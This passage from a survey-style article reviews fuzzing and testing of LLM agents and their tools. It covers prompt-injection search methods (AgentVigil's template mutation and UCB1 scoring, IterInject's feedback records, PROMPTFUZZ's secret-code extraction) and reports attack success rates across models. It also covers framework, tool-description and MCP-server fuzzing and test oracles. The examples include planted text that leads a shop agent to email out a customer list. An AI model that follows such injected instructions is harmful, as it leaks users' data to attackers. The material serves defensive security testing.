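Even here, developers disagree about who is responsible for the flaw. LangChain, which is also among the 20 applications, accepts a report of prompt injection only if the injection exploits a vulnerability in a framework's code. It leaves the rest to application developers and advises them to assume that a model may use any permission it has. For instance, if an agent's database account can delete data, they should expect the agent to delete some. OpenClaw similarly closes a report of prompt injection if the injection bypasses no policy, login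 or sandbox. A chain could therefore endanger users without counting as a bug in the framework.

Wu and colleagues' remedies would make the question easier to settle because they would give testers a written rule to test against. They recommend replacing free-text commands with fixed templates, labelling data passed between tools with its origin, and blocking untrusted values just before a sink. For example, if the downloader labelled the spreadsheet script as coming from outside, the script runner could block it.

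### Writing the rule down first

TrustProbe, another fuzzer for agents, starts from such a rule. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, used it to test skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users install to extend an agent. The attacker is the skill's author. Under the rule, content from a skill may reach a sensitive operation only if at least one of these conditions holds:

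- the agent's software has validated the content for that operation
- the user has consented to that kind of use
- the content's origin is still known at the point where the software enforces its policy

TrustProbe rewrites skills until a marker reaches a sink, much as AgentFuzz does with requests. It also checks that the run followed the expected path through the code, then separately verifies that it caused observable harm. This is stricter than ChainFuzzer's oracle for system commands. In one test on OpenClaw, the user asked the agent only to use an installed skill and follow its instructions. The skill supplied a harmless test command, and the agent ran it.

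The team confirmed 104 vulnerabilities in 11 agents. When they sent the same skill text to the agents directly as a prompt, only 33 remained exploitable. An agent can therefore respond differently to the same text depending on its source, and tests that use only the user's messages may miss flaws that a third party could exploit.

A critic could still object that a user who installs a skill has agreed to let it give instructions. OpenClaw has a setting that fits this view, which automatically trusts programs bundled with an installed skill. Wang and colleagues reject the view, but they state their conditions, so a critic can point to the one in dispute, which is what the user consented to.

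ChainFuzzer, like AgentFuzz, misses harm that involves no function on its list of sinks. *AgentRaft* (2026) describes a tool that looks for one such harm, the overexposure of data. For example, the shop agent might email a supplier every customer's address when the supplier needs only one. Like ChainFuzzer, the tool maps which of the agent's tools can feed which others and writes prompts to trigger the resulting chains, but it then compares the data that moved with the data the task required, which has to be judged for each task.

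Chains can also span multiple agents, as when one agent fetches a document and another passes it as an argument to its own tool. *ToFu* does not yet support such systems. Its checks on individual tools could stay the same, but the fuzzer would have to apply them at every tool the run reaches and track state across all the agents.

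## Fuzzing applications from outside, without their source code

Many agents run on a company's servers, where an outside tester can neither read the code nor attach monitoring to it. The tester can still type requests, plant text where the agent will read it, and observe the results. With the shop agent, a tester could plant a delivery note containing an instruction to email the customer list to the tester's address. The tester could then ask the agent about late orders and check whether the list arrives.

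A success of this kind is hard to dispute, but the tester learns very little from a failure. AgentFuzz records which functions ran, so it can distinguish a request that reached the wrong tool from one that stopped just before the sink. A tester working from outside sees the same empty inbox whether the model never read the note or almost followed it.

Successes can also be rare. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 8.5 per cent of attempts worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5. At the lower rate, a tester needs about 200 attempts on average per success. A search that relies on such infrequent feedback, which researchers call sparse, is close to guessing.

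### PROMPTFUZZ, an early attempt

*PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on its own, without tools. The fuzzer put each attack directly into the model's input, between two sets of instructions for resisting attacks. An attack succeeded if the model revealed a secret access code or, in a second set of tests, printed a particular phrase. A program can check for either by searching the reply.

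PROMPTFUZZ gets more information out of these yes-or-no results by trying each attack on up to 150 defences. An attack that beats 30 out of 150 scores 20 per cent, so the fuzzer can rank it against others. The fuzzer first uses a small part of its budget to test 80 attacks written by people and five ways of altering them, then concentrates on whatever worked best. It stops testing a new attack once that attack can no longer reach half the best score so far.

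The best attack it produced extracted the code from 65 per cent of the defences, compared with 21 per cent for the best of the original 80. For the fixed phrase, the figures were 75 and 18 per cent. GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so these numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but later fuzzers kept much of the design.

An unrelated tool has almost the same name. The PromptFuzz in *Prompt Fuzzing for Fuzz Driver Generation* (2023) alters prompts so that a language model writes programs that call a code library's functions. It looks for bugs in the library, which contains no model.

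### How AgentVigil searches

AgentVigil applies the same approach to agents that read untrusted content. Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025) first presented it as AgentFuzzer, which is unrelated to AgentFuzz. ChainFuzzer also injects content through tools, but it needs the application's source code. AgentVigil needs only feedback on whether each attack succeeded.

Each test pairs a task that an innocent user wants done with one that an attacker wants done, such as answering a question about a calendar and stealing a credit card number.

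1. It starts from a collection of attack templates that the researchers gathered from published work, websites and their own ideas. The templates have gaps for the name of the model, the user's task and the attacker's goal.
2. It tries the templates on a set of these pairs and gives each template a score.
3. It picks a promising template and asks a small language model to change it. The model may shorten, expand or reword the template, combine it with another, or write a new one in a similar style. AgentVigil chooses among these five mutators at random.
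4. It tests the result, adds it to the collection with its own score, and returns to step 3.

The score rewards attacks that work on many tasks, with a bonus for tasks that no earlier attack had broken:

```
score = successes / tasks + C × (newly broken tasks / tasks)
```

Suppose C is 1 and AgentVigil tries two attacks on 20 tasks. One succeeds on six tasks, all of which earlier attacks had broken, and scores 0.30. The other succeeds on five, including two that no earlier attack had broken, so it scores 0.25 plus a bonus of 0.10, or 0.35. Without the bonus, the fuzzer might keep refining attacks that all work on the same easy tasks.

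If AgentVigil always extended the attack with the highest score, it might never find out what the others could become. It therefore uses a rule called UCB1, which adds a second bonus for attacks that it has rarely extended:

```
priority = score + K × √( ln(N + 1) / n )
```

Here n is the number of variants descended from an attack, and N is the sum of n over all attacks. With K = 0.5 and N = 30, an attack that scores 0.50 and has ten descendants gets a priority of about 0.8. An attack that scores 0.35 but has only two descendants gets about 1.0, so AgentVigil extends that one next.

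### Results on models from 2024 and early 2025

Wang and colleagues used two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and VWA-adv. AgentDojo simulates personal assistants that handle things like email, bank accounts and travel bookings. In VWA-adv, agents browse websites while an attacker tries to mislead them about what they see or divert them to another goal. The team fuzzed agents on 142 AgentDojo tasks and 99 VWA-adv tasks, and kept a similar number of each for later tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which an attack succeeded.

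| Benchmark and model | Benchmark's own attacks | AgentVigil's starting templates | After fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, o3-mini | 38 | 63 | 71 |
| VWA-adv, GPT-4o | 36 | 54 | 70 |

The paper presents the results as nearly double those of the benchmarks' own attacks, but most of the gain came from better templates, before any fuzzing. On AgentDojo, the templates added 25 points and the search added eight. On VWA-adv, the templates added 18 points and the search added 16.

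The templates and the search also depend on each other. When the search started from AgentDojo's own attacks, it stopped making progress after about four of the ten rounds. When it used the good templates but chose which to extend at random, it progressed much more slowly.

The 70 per cent for VWA-adv covers the whole fuzzing run. At least one of the five highest-scoring attacks worked on 60 per cent of the same tasks, so an attacker with only one chance to plant text would probably do worse than that.

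The team then tried the five best attacks from each benchmark on held-out tasks, including on models the fuzzer had never run against.

| Benchmark | Model | Benchmark's own attacks (%) | AgentVigil's five best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | o3-mini (fuzzed) | 34 | 65 |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 43 |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 25 | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 | 4 |
| VWA-adv | GPT-4o (fuzzed) | 44 | 59 |
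| VWA-adv | GPT-4o-mini | 29 | 54 |
| VWA-adv | Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 50 | 67 |
| VWA-adv | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 42 |

The attacks transferred well to new tasks on the same model, but much less reliably to other models. In three of the six cases, including both with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the fuzzed attacks did worse than the benchmark's own attacks. The researchers suspect that Claude was more vulnerable to simpler attacks. A tester who changes the model behind an agent should therefore run the search again instead of only replaying the old attacks.

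Defences also weakened the attacks. On AgentDojo, a classifier that looks for injected instructions cut AgentVigil's success rate from 71 to 25 per cent, and repeating the user's request after each tool call cut it to 12 per cent. The benchmark's own attacks succeeded more often against the second defence, at 21 per cent. The team developed AgentVigil's attacks on agents with no defences before testing them on protected ones, so fuzzing a protected agent directly might find more attacks that work.

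### The case against fixed lists

Sauter writes in *Does Fuzzing LLMs Actually Work?*, an article from the testing company promptfoo, that fuzzing is "rarely successful" against LLM applications. Her example is a chatbot that helps people find hotels and rejects any message that isn't about a trip. It could reject all 10,000 stock attacks a tester sends, while an attack inside a request for a Miami hotel under $500 would have a much better chance. She contrasts this with SQL injection, where tools do very well by working through a fixed list.

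Promptfoo sells a tool that writes attacks for a particular application, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Sauter also uses "fuzzing" to mean replaying a fixed list. Her objection to that is a good one, but it doesn't apply to feedback-guided search such as AgentVigil's, which changes its attacks according to what has worked.

The PROMPTFUZZ experiments suggest that tailoring attacks to the target helps. Together, five attacks that people had written for another dataset extracted the access code from only 13 per cent of the defences. The 80 starting attacks, which came from the same online game as the defences, extracted it from 75 per cent. The larger number of attacks explains some of the difference.

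Those experiments also show that feedback can help a fuzzer beat defences that resist every starting attack. None of the 80 starting attacks could get the code past 38 of the defences. When Yu and colleagues ran their fuzzer on just those 38, it eventually beat 68 per cent of them. For the fixed phrase, 30 defences had resisted every starting attack, and the fuzzer beat 97 per cent of them. In the main experiments, some of the best final attacks came from starting attacks with very low scores, which a tester choosing from the list would probably have thrown away.

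Fixed lists of attacks are still worth trying first. The attacks that came with VWA-adv cost almost nothing to run and succeeded on about half of the tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An application that resists every attack on a list still needs further testing.

### Guided search on 2026 models

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IterInject*, compared fixed attacks with two kinds of guided search on four newer models. Because AgentVigil's code was not public, they reimplemented it from the paper. Their own method, IterInject, uses more information from each failed attempt. It records whether the agent carried out the attack fully or in part, noticed and refused it, or ignored it, along with a short description of what happened. A language model uses that record to write the next attempt.

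The table gives success rates in per cent. InjecAgent is another benchmark for agents with tools.

| Model | AgentDojo: fixed | AgentDojo: AgentVigil | AgentDojo: IterInject | InjecAgent: fixed | InjecAgent: AgentVigil | InjecAgent: IterInject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6 | 18.2 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 18.2 | 33.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1 | 23.1 | 26.5 | 2.0 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9 | 39.2 | 47.8 | 3.2 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
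| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3 | 29.0 | 32.4 | 3.6 | 53.6 | 64.5 |

Guided search beat the fixed attacks on every model. On InjecAgent, a developer who ran only the fixed attacks would have thought all four models were nearly immune. AgentVigil gained only three to seven points on AgentDojo, but this version had a small budget and started from the benchmark's own attacks. The original study had found that AgentVigil made little progress from that starting point.

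The comparison favors guided search because each fixed attack got only one attempt at a case, while the searches tried new versions until one worked or the budget ran out. Some of the gain must come from the extra attempts. Each result also comes from a single run.

Chen and colleagues' experiments with parts of IterInject removed are a fairer test of feedback. They used Qwen3.5-27B on InjecAgent and measured how often an attack could make the agent take a harmful action or find private data and send it out.

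| Version | Harmful action (%) | Data stolen and sent (%) | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own attack | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Refinement only | 18 | 11 | 3.9 |
| Prepared templates only | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Templates and refinement | 67 | 34 | 2.5 |
| The same, with a full record of earlier attempts | 69 | 60 | 2.7 |

The last two versions used almost the same number of rounds, so extra attempts are unlikely to explain the rise from 34 to 60 per cent. The record made little difference to harmful actions, which need only one step. It helped far more with data theft, where the agent must complete two steps and it is useful to know which one failed.

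IterInject requires access to the agent's tool calls and replies, which a company testing its own product usually has but an outsider often doesn't. *VeriGrey* also adds monitoring to the agent, and treats an attack as interesting if it produces a new sequence of tool calls. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, it reports a 33 per cent improvement over a black-box fuzzer. It rewrites attacks so that the attacker's goal looks like a necessary step in the user's task, because models tend not to follow instructions unrelated to the user's request.

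Another approach is to train a model to write the attacks. *Learning to Inject* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, rewarding attacks that succeed without disrupting the user's task. On AgentDojo, the trained model's attacks succeeded 58 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11 per cent against GPT-5-nano, compared with 24 and 2 per cent for the best fixed templates.

Chen and colleagues also tried IterInject on Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, running MiniMax-M2.1 instead of Claude. The full method succeeded on five of nine goals, compared with one for a disguised attack written without feedback. None of the three goals that involved lasting changes to files was fully achieved. The researchers had set the agent to approve its own tool calls, so a user who reads each request before approving it might stop some of these attacks.

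These results don't show how well AgentVigil would do against the strongest models, but other benchmarks suggest that its success would vary widely from model to model. In the legal tasks of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), injected text succeeded in 58 per cent of cases with GPT-5.4 and 56 per cent with Gemini 3 Pro, but only 10 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and found an average success rate of 20 per cent, as judged by a language model. Newer models were not always safer, as the rate was 42 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview and 34 per cent for the much older GPT-4o-mini.

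### What a result from outside shows

A successful attack shows that an input worked on one configuration, meaning one version of the model with its system prompt, tools and data. Small changes to the configuration can affect whether an attack succeeds. Wang and colleagues repeated some of their tests on a version of o3-mini released about six weeks after the one they had fuzzed, and the success rate of AgentDojo's own unchanged attacks rose from 38 per cent to about 50.

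A tester who can't see the code or the trajectory can't identify all the causes of a result. If the customer list arrives in the tester's inbox, the model followed an instruction it should have ignored. But the email tool may also lack a list of permitted addresses, and the agent's database account may have access to records it doesn't need. Each of these problems has a different fix.

When an agent has read dozens of emails and pages, finding the text that carried the attack can be a separate task. *PI-Hunter* (2026) addresses this task. On AgentVigil's attacks against Gemini 3.1 Pro, it raised the share of injected sources correctly identified from 26 to 83 per cent.

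Failed attacks are even harder to interpret. In the legal tasks, the open model OSS-120B had a lower attack rate than the GPT models partly because it could not handle enough text at once and missed the injected content, so a version that could handle more text might be easier to attack. *Learning to Inject* suggests that its success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was low probably because a hosting service filtered the inputs before they reached the model. An application that accessed the same model another way might not have that protection.

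Many failed attacks do not show that an application is safe. In the public competition, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5 per cent of attempts, but attackers got it to carry out 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours at least once.

From outside, a tester can rule out some of the less reassuring explanations for a failed attack. With the shop agent, the tester could put a harmless made-up fact, such as the colour of a customer's front door, in the same delivery note and ask the agent about it. If the agent can't answer, it may never have read the note, and the failed attack is weak evidence of whether it would have obeyed.

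## Testing the frameworks and tools beneath the model

A tester who works through the model can't control what the model passes to the code behind it. The tester can instead call a parser or a database tool directly, with any arguments, and run thousands of tests without waiting for a model.

This code is also easier to specify than the model's replies. Suppose the shop agent's query tool takes a month. A type hint can require a whole number, and a data schema (a machine-readable description of valid input) can limit it to between 1 and 12. The documentation can state that the tool returns the number of orders shipped late that month. The tester then knows which inputs are valid and roughly what the tool should return.

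The code is still hard to test automatically. Frameworks such as LangChain use the Pydantic library to check data against its schema at runtime, and this check rejects most random inputs before they reach the code being tested. Exceptions also don't reliably indicate bugs. The query tool should raise an error for month 13 but not for month 12, and a wrong count raises no exception.

### Valid inputs that press on the boundaries

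Long and colleagues designed LogicHunter with these difficulties in mind. For each framework function, LogicHunter collects the source code, type hints, documentation and examples of how real projects use the function. A language model uses this material to write a short program that calls the function, and repairs the program if it doesn't run. The model then writes variations that stay within the schema but use extreme values or an unusual order of calls, with more variations for more complicated functions.

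The examples from real projects help because many framework functions only work after other objects have been set up correctly. LogicHunter produced 4,324 working programs with these examples and 2,074 without them.

Each variation also contains assertions, which the team calls behavioural probes, about what the function should do. The paper's example tests a LangChain parser that extracts tool calls from a model's reply. The test configures the parser to return only the first call to one named tool, then supplies a reply containing calls to different tools. The probes check that the parser returns a result and that the result is a call to the named tool.

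This could catch a parser that misses a tool call. Suppose the shop agent's model outputs a call to fetch a web page and then a call to query a database, and the program needs the first database query. A faulty parser might take the first call of any kind, find that it isn't a query, and return nothing. The program would then continue as if the model had output no query.

The paper compares this test with two others for the same part of LangChain. A conventional test generator created a parser and asserted that its settings had their default values, which is true whether or not the parser works. A fuzzer used random characters as the tool's name and made no assertions, so it could only have detected a crash.

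### An agent as the judge

LogicHunter ran about 40,000 tests on LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, and about 11,000 failed. It merged failures from the same line or assertion, then removed those caused by the test script, which left 3,259. LogicHunter discards every test that passes, so it can't find a silent bug unless one of its probes checks for it.

A probe is a model's guess about what the developers intended and may be wrong, so LogicHunter gives each remaining failure to an agent called the Agentic Oracle. The agent can look up source code, search the documentation and run code, and it must investigate for several rounds before giving a verdict. LogicHunter reports a bug only if the agent concludes in each of four separate sessions that the code is faulty, contradicts its documentation or damages data. It doesn't count misuse of the framework, confusing design or errors on inputs that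 the framework isn't guaranteed to handle.

In one case, a test stored the same fact twice in a LlamaIndex graph store, a database of relations between things, and got back two copies instead of the expected one. The agent read the source code and found that the store kept facts as Python lists but looked for duplicates using tuples. Python never treats a list and a tuple as equal, so the check for duplicates never found any.

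LogicHunter found 40 previously unknown bugs: 19 in LlamaIndex, 18 in LangChain and three in CrewAI. Developers had confirmed 30 of them and fixed 26 when the paper appeared. The 40 bugs are distinct failures that a developer would notice, and they stem from 32 underlying causes.

Only eight of the 40 bugs raised an unexpected exception, whereas crashes and errors made up more than half of the fixed framework bugs in the earlier survey. The difference is partly because LogicHunter was built to look for silent failures, but it also fits the suspicion that users mostly report bugs they can see.

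### What the 91 per cent measures

To measure the oracle's precision, the team sampled 1,000 distinct failures from LogicHunter's tests, and two developers labelled each one. Only 28 were real bugs. The team then compared the oracle with passive judges, language models that are given a fixed set of information and can't investigate further. The counts below are calculated from the published rates and rounded to whole numbers.

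| Judge | Real bugs found (of 28) | False alarms (of 972) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: every failure reported | 28 | 972 | 2.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, given the test and its error | 26 | 187 | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.2, given the test and its error | 17 | 41 | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.2, also given the documentation | 18 | 46 | 29.0% |
| Agentic Oracle, using GPT-5-mini | 20 | 2 | 91.2% |

A developer would review about 11 reports to find ten real bugs using the oracle, compared with about 34 using the best passive judge.

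Long and colleagues attribute the improvement to active investigation, but their experiments with parts of the oracle removed suggest a more complicated explanation.

| Version of the Agentic Oracle | Real bugs found (of 28) | False alarms (of 972) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 20 | 2 | 91% |
| No search or code-running tools | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| No agreement between sessions | 24 | 12 | 67% |
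| Tools only, in a simple agent | 24 | 20 | 55% |

The oracle was just as precise without its tools but found half as many bugs. When four sessions no longer had to agree, it found more bugs but raised six times as many false alarms. Tools clearly help, since a simple agent that had them reached 55 per cent precision with the same model that managed 12 per cent as a passive judge. But much of the rise from 55 to 91 per cent came from requiring agreement. A passive judge with the same requirement would have been a fairer comparison.

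The precision figure is also based on only about 22 reports per run. Results varied little across five runs, but every run used the same 1,000 failures. Another sample, or failures from a different test generator, could give a noticeably different result.

The oracle recognised 61 per cent of a separate set of 31 bugs that developers had already fixed, while GPT-5.2, used as a passive judge, recognised 70 per cent. Some of these bugs were hard for the oracle to confirm by running code because they involved outside services or long sequences of steps.

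### Why the other test generators reported no bugs

The team also ran four existing test generators on the frameworks, and none reported a bug. This is weaker evidence for LogicHunter than it seems, because those tools were not designed for this task. Pynguin and TELPA generate tests that record what a program does now, so that developers notice if a later change alters it. If the program is already wrong, the test records the wrong behaviour as correct.

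TitanFuzz and Fuzz4All detect bugs mainly through hard crashes, such as memory errors, and treat ordinary Python exceptions as noise. The three frameworks are written almost entirely in Python, where memory errors are very rare.

Long and colleagues therefore made a second comparison that doesn't depend on the tools' own oracles. They checked the 506 failures that remained after filtering the four tools' results, both with the Agentic Oracle and by hand. Only one was a real bug, and LogicHunter had found it too. In the labelled sample of LogicHunter's failures, about 6 per cent of those that passed the same filter were real bugs.

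TitanFuzz produced 485 of the 506 failures after starting from LogicHunter's working programs, so the difference must come largely from how the two tools changed those programs and what they checked afterwards.

### Errors in a tool's description

A tool can also fail because its description misleads the model, even if its code works as the developer intended. Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *ToolFuzz*. They first tried AFL, a conventional fuzzer, on an agent's tool, but after several hours it had not produced one input that an agent would realistically send.

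ToolFuzz looks for two kinds of failure. To find runtime errors, it first fuzzes a tool without the agent. In the paper's example, a map search accepts only queries of fewer than 100 characters, but its description doesn't mention the limit. The fuzzer finds a long postal address that breaks the tool. A language model checks that the address is a reasonable input according to the description, then writes an ordinary request that includes it. ToolFuzz counts the failure only if the error also occurs when the agent handles that request.

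To find wrong answers, ToolFuzz tests an agent with several wordings of the same question. In a test of the map tool, one request for grocery shops near San Jose returned ten results and three rewordings returned none. ToolFuzz flags a set of questions if the tool's inputs differ, its outputs differ, and a language model judges that the agent's answer doesn't match an expected one. The expected answer is the most common of several that a model gives without using the tool. The first two checks count anything short of an exact match as a difference, and different wordings will often produce one, so much of the filtering probably depends on the model's judgement.

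Milev and colleagues tested 32 public LangChain tools and 35 that they wrote themselves. They compared ToolFuzz with two simpler methods in which a language model wrote the test questions, one from the tool's description alone and the other from the description and the code. They checked by hand every question flagged for a wrong answer.

| Method | Questions tried | Flagged | Real failures | False alarms |
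|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the description | 7,308 | 124 | 11 | 113 |
| Model reads the description and code | 9,701 | 178 | 15 | 163 |
| ToolFuzz | 2,521 | 1,156 | 622 | 534 |

ToolFuzz did far better than the other methods, although 46 per cent of its reports were false alarms. The table counts questions, however, and many questions can expose the same flaw. The team also counted distinct errors for runtime errors, and there the three methods were almost equal at 38, 42 and 41. ToolFuzz was more efficient, using 3,297 questions while the others used more than 20,000 each.

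One of the wrong answers came from a tool that searches PubMed, a database of medical papers. When asked for cancer papers from 2020, the agent included "2020" in its search words and got a paper from 2024. PubMed has a syntax for dates, but the tool's description didn't include it. The researchers added the syntax to the description, and the agent found papers from the right year without any change to the code.

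They also had a language model rewrite tool descriptions using the failures that ToolFuzz had found. With a set of file-management tools, the share of tasks an agent completed rose from 22 to 33 per cent. But a rewrite based only on the existing description and code reached 32 per cent, so the failures added little. The failures helped more with a tool for running terminal commands, where success rose from 22 to 30 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the best rewrite made without them.

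### Fuzzing the servers that supply tools

Many agents now get their tools from MCP servers. Each server publishes a list of its tools, with the name, description and argument schema of each. A fuzzer can use this list to generate valid calls, and the descriptions can suggest which behaviour would be unsafe. For example, a file path and a web address may both be text arguments, but they need different tests.

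*ToFu* builds on this idea with 74 hand-written security checks, such as whether a tool opens files outside its permitted folder. A language model reads each tool's description, chooses the checks that apply, and decides whether the tool should accept or reject a suspicious input. It also writes the first test inputs. The fuzzer then varies the arguments within the tool's schema and calls the tool for 60 seconds, keeping inputs that reach new code. The model is not used during fuzzing or to decide whether a call broke a rule.

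The team narrowed 13,875 public records to 273 servers that it could run properly. ToFu reported 508 possible bugs. On manual review, 103 were not vulnerabilities and 152 were duplicates, which left 253 bugs in 118 servers.

| What the tool did | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Returned text from the input without making it safe to display | 115 |
| Reached files outside its permitted folder | 64 |
| Let the input forge entries in a log | 58 |
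| Contacted an address it should have refused | 7 |
| Exposed sensitive data | 5 |
| Let the input run a system command | 3 |
| Left a temporary file behind | 1 |

The bugs in this total vary widely in severity. Unsafe text in a tool's output does little harm unless another program displays it as a web page or otherwise acts on it, and a forged log entry matters only to someone who relies on the log. These two kinds make up more than two-thirds of the bugs. The file-access bugs are more worrying, and finding them depended most on reading the tool descriptions. When the team stopped the language model from choosing checks, the number of suspected file-access bugs fell from about 100 to zero.

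Running every check on every tool more than doubled the number of reports, and over 90 per cent of the reports on tools that ToFu had not otherwise flagged were false.

A fuzzer that calls real tools can also cause damage. During the experiments, one server deleted files outside its workspace and another shut down terminal sessions that it didn't own. Testers need to isolate the fuzzer from anything they want to keep.

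ToFu can only test tools that run successfully, and many need an account or a password. In a server for Google Workspace, only one tool worked, because the test machine had no Google account. The servers that handle the most sensitive data may therefore get the least testing. ToFu can also miss faults that occur when developers declare or register a tool incorrectly. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) lists 16 such issues, in which the tools were in the code but clients could not find or use them properly.

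### When the schema is not enforced

A schema protects a program only if the program enforces it, and most developers leave enforcement to the official MCP libraries. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the protocol's schema with the official Python and TypeScript libraries. When a library had no check for a schema rule, the tool built an invalid message and tested whether the library accepted it. For rules that appear only in the written documentation, a language model looked for missing checks in the code.

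They confirmed 13 gaps in the Python library and 19 in the TypeScript one. In one case, the schema requires a number between 0 and 1, but the Python library accepted 1001. Both libraries passed every applicable check in the protocol's official test suite, which missed all of these gaps. The suite sends messages to a running program and observes the replies. If it builds its messages with a library that blocks invalid ones, it can't test how the program would handle them.

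The team also sent two malformed web addresses to public servers whose operators had given permission. All 32 servers that completed the connection accepted both. The gaps therefore exist in working software, but a malformed address causes harm only if later code opens, displays or otherwise trusts it.

### Which bugs an attacker could trigger

LogicHunter calls framework functions from its own Python code, which an outside attacker usually can't do. An attacker who can only type to the shop agent, or plant a delivery note, has to get a harmful value through the model and into the faulty function. Long and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could do this for their 40 bugs. Six involve schemas or configuration, which a developer normally controls. The four parsing bugs look easier to reach, because an attacker can influence which tools the model calls and with what arguments.

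The duplicate facts in LlamaIndex are a borderline case. The team found a real agent that used this kind of store to help choose its tools, and repeated facts could bias its choice. An attacker who could add documents to the store might give a false statement more weight by repeating it. That would be an attack only if the agent's choices affected something the attacker had no right to influence. Otherwise the duplication is a reliability bug, like the failed search for a long address, which affects only the user who triggers it.

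LogicHunter is also designed to ignore some of the inputs that would most interest an attacker and that a security tester would want to send. It generates only inputs that fit the schema, and its oracle discards errors on inputs that the framework was never guaranteed to handle. These choices reduce false alarms for developers who want to fix ordinary bugs.

ToFu argues that a tool should treat every argument as hostile, because the model's output may contain text that an attacker chose. Its test asked a model to repeat text written in the format that an agent framework expects for tool calls, and the framework ran the repeated text as a real call. ToFu reproduced this in six frameworks. A well-formed call is therefore not necessarily trustworthy, though another model might refuse to repeat the text, and an application might limit which tools a user can reach.

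The ToFu paper also tests VIPER-MCP, the scanner by Sun, Kang and colleagues, on the same 273 servers. VIPER-MCP searches the code for suspicious data flows and then tries to exploit them through an agent. It flagged 48 servers but confirmed an exploit in only 11, and four of those exploits used tools that are supposed to run code or commands. Flaws it didn't confirm may still be exploitable. In one server, its agent tried only a harmless public address, while ToFu found that the tool would also contact forbidden ones.

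If an MCP server accepts connections from the internet without a login, anyone can send it a tool call directly, without prompting a model. A model that refuses harmful requests therefore can't protect the server. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes Corvus, a scanner that tests internet-facing servers by calling them directly. For example, Corvus sends addresses that should be reachable only from inside a cloud provider's network, and looks for error messages that reveal internal file paths. It also requests the list of tools twice, to catch servers that change a tool's definition during a session without announcing it.

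## Deciding what counts as a failure without a formal specification

A test oracle, such as AgentFuzz's check for a marker at a dangerous call, can take the form of a function:

```
o(x, b) = pass or fail
```

The input x includes any records or web pages the agent reads, and the behaviour b consists of the agent's reply, its tool calls and any changes it makes to stored data. A complete specification would determine, for every x and b, whether b is a failure. Testers of LLM applications mostly have partial oracles, which detect some kinds of failure and pass everything else.

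Consider an invented agent that handles refunds for a shop. It can look up orders, pay refunds and email customers. Its system prompt tells it to:

- refund only orders that belong to the customer who is asking
- refund items that arrived damaged, or that the customer sent back within 30 days
- get a manager's approval for any refund above £100
- tell the customer the amount and wait for a yes before paying
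- give a reason when it refuses

The prompt doesn't forbid paying the same refund twice, because the developer never thought of it.

The table compares six oracle sources for this agent. The access policy limits refunds to the signed-in customer's orders and blocks any refund above £100 that lacks a recorded approval. The relation requires two wordings of the same request to produce the same refund. The human reviewer is careful and has the shop's records. The human reviewer and the model judge each review one run at a time. "Maybe" means the verdict depends on the details of the case or on what the judge notices.

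| Failure | Ban on running an attacker's code | Schema and access policy | Relation between runs | Rules in the prompt | Human reviewer | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a complaint makes a tool run an attacker's code | Yes | Maybe | No | No | Yes | Maybe |
| The agent refunds someone else's order | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Maybe |
| It pays £400 without approval | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Maybe |
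| Two wordings of one complaint get £20 and £60, both allowed | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| It pays the same refund twice | No | No | No | No | Yes | Maybe |
| It politely refuses a valid claim | No | No | Maybe | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |
| It promises the money a week too early | No | No | No | No | Yes | Maybe |

Only the relation detects the inconsistent refunds, because each amount is acceptable by itself. None of the written rules detects the double refund. The human reviewer does best overall but is too slow to check every run.

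### What a verdict rests on

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which a language model writes a test oracle or acts as one. They sort oracles by their source of authority, which is what a tester would cite to defend a verdict. This is separate from the mechanism that produces the verdict. Suppose two model judges review the refund agent, and only one has the shop's refund policy. The mechanism is the same, but a developer who disputes a verdict can check the policy if the judge had it, and otherwise has only the model's opinion.

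| Source of authority | Studies |
|---|---|
| A written description of what the software should do | 35 |
| The current code or its existing tests | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | 17 |
| Criteria that a person supplied | 7 |
| A separate implementation | 5 |
| An earlier version of the software | 2 |

In 42 of the 83 studies, the oracle needed no specification. Studies reported oracles that were too weak to catch faults more often than oracles that were too strict (38 to 11). Mughal and Bilal caution that the problems studies report most often may not be the most common.

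The review excludes studies in which the software under test is itself a language model, so its counts describe the testing of ordinary software. The distinction between source and mechanism also applies to agents. The review also criticizes the studies because only 13 planted faults to see whether the oracle would catch them, and that criticism probably applies to agents too. With the refund agent, a tester could take a recorded run, change the refund from £40 to £400, and check that the oracle fails the altered run.

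### Stating the rules as a policy

The access policy in the table is simple, but newer policy languages can express more. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy describes the permitted sequences of tool calls using a form of regular expression, the notation programmers use for patterns in text. The agent may make a call only if the calls so far, plus the new one, could be the start of a permitted sequence. The policy can also store a value from one call and compare it with a later one. In simplified notation, a rule for the refund agent might be:

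```
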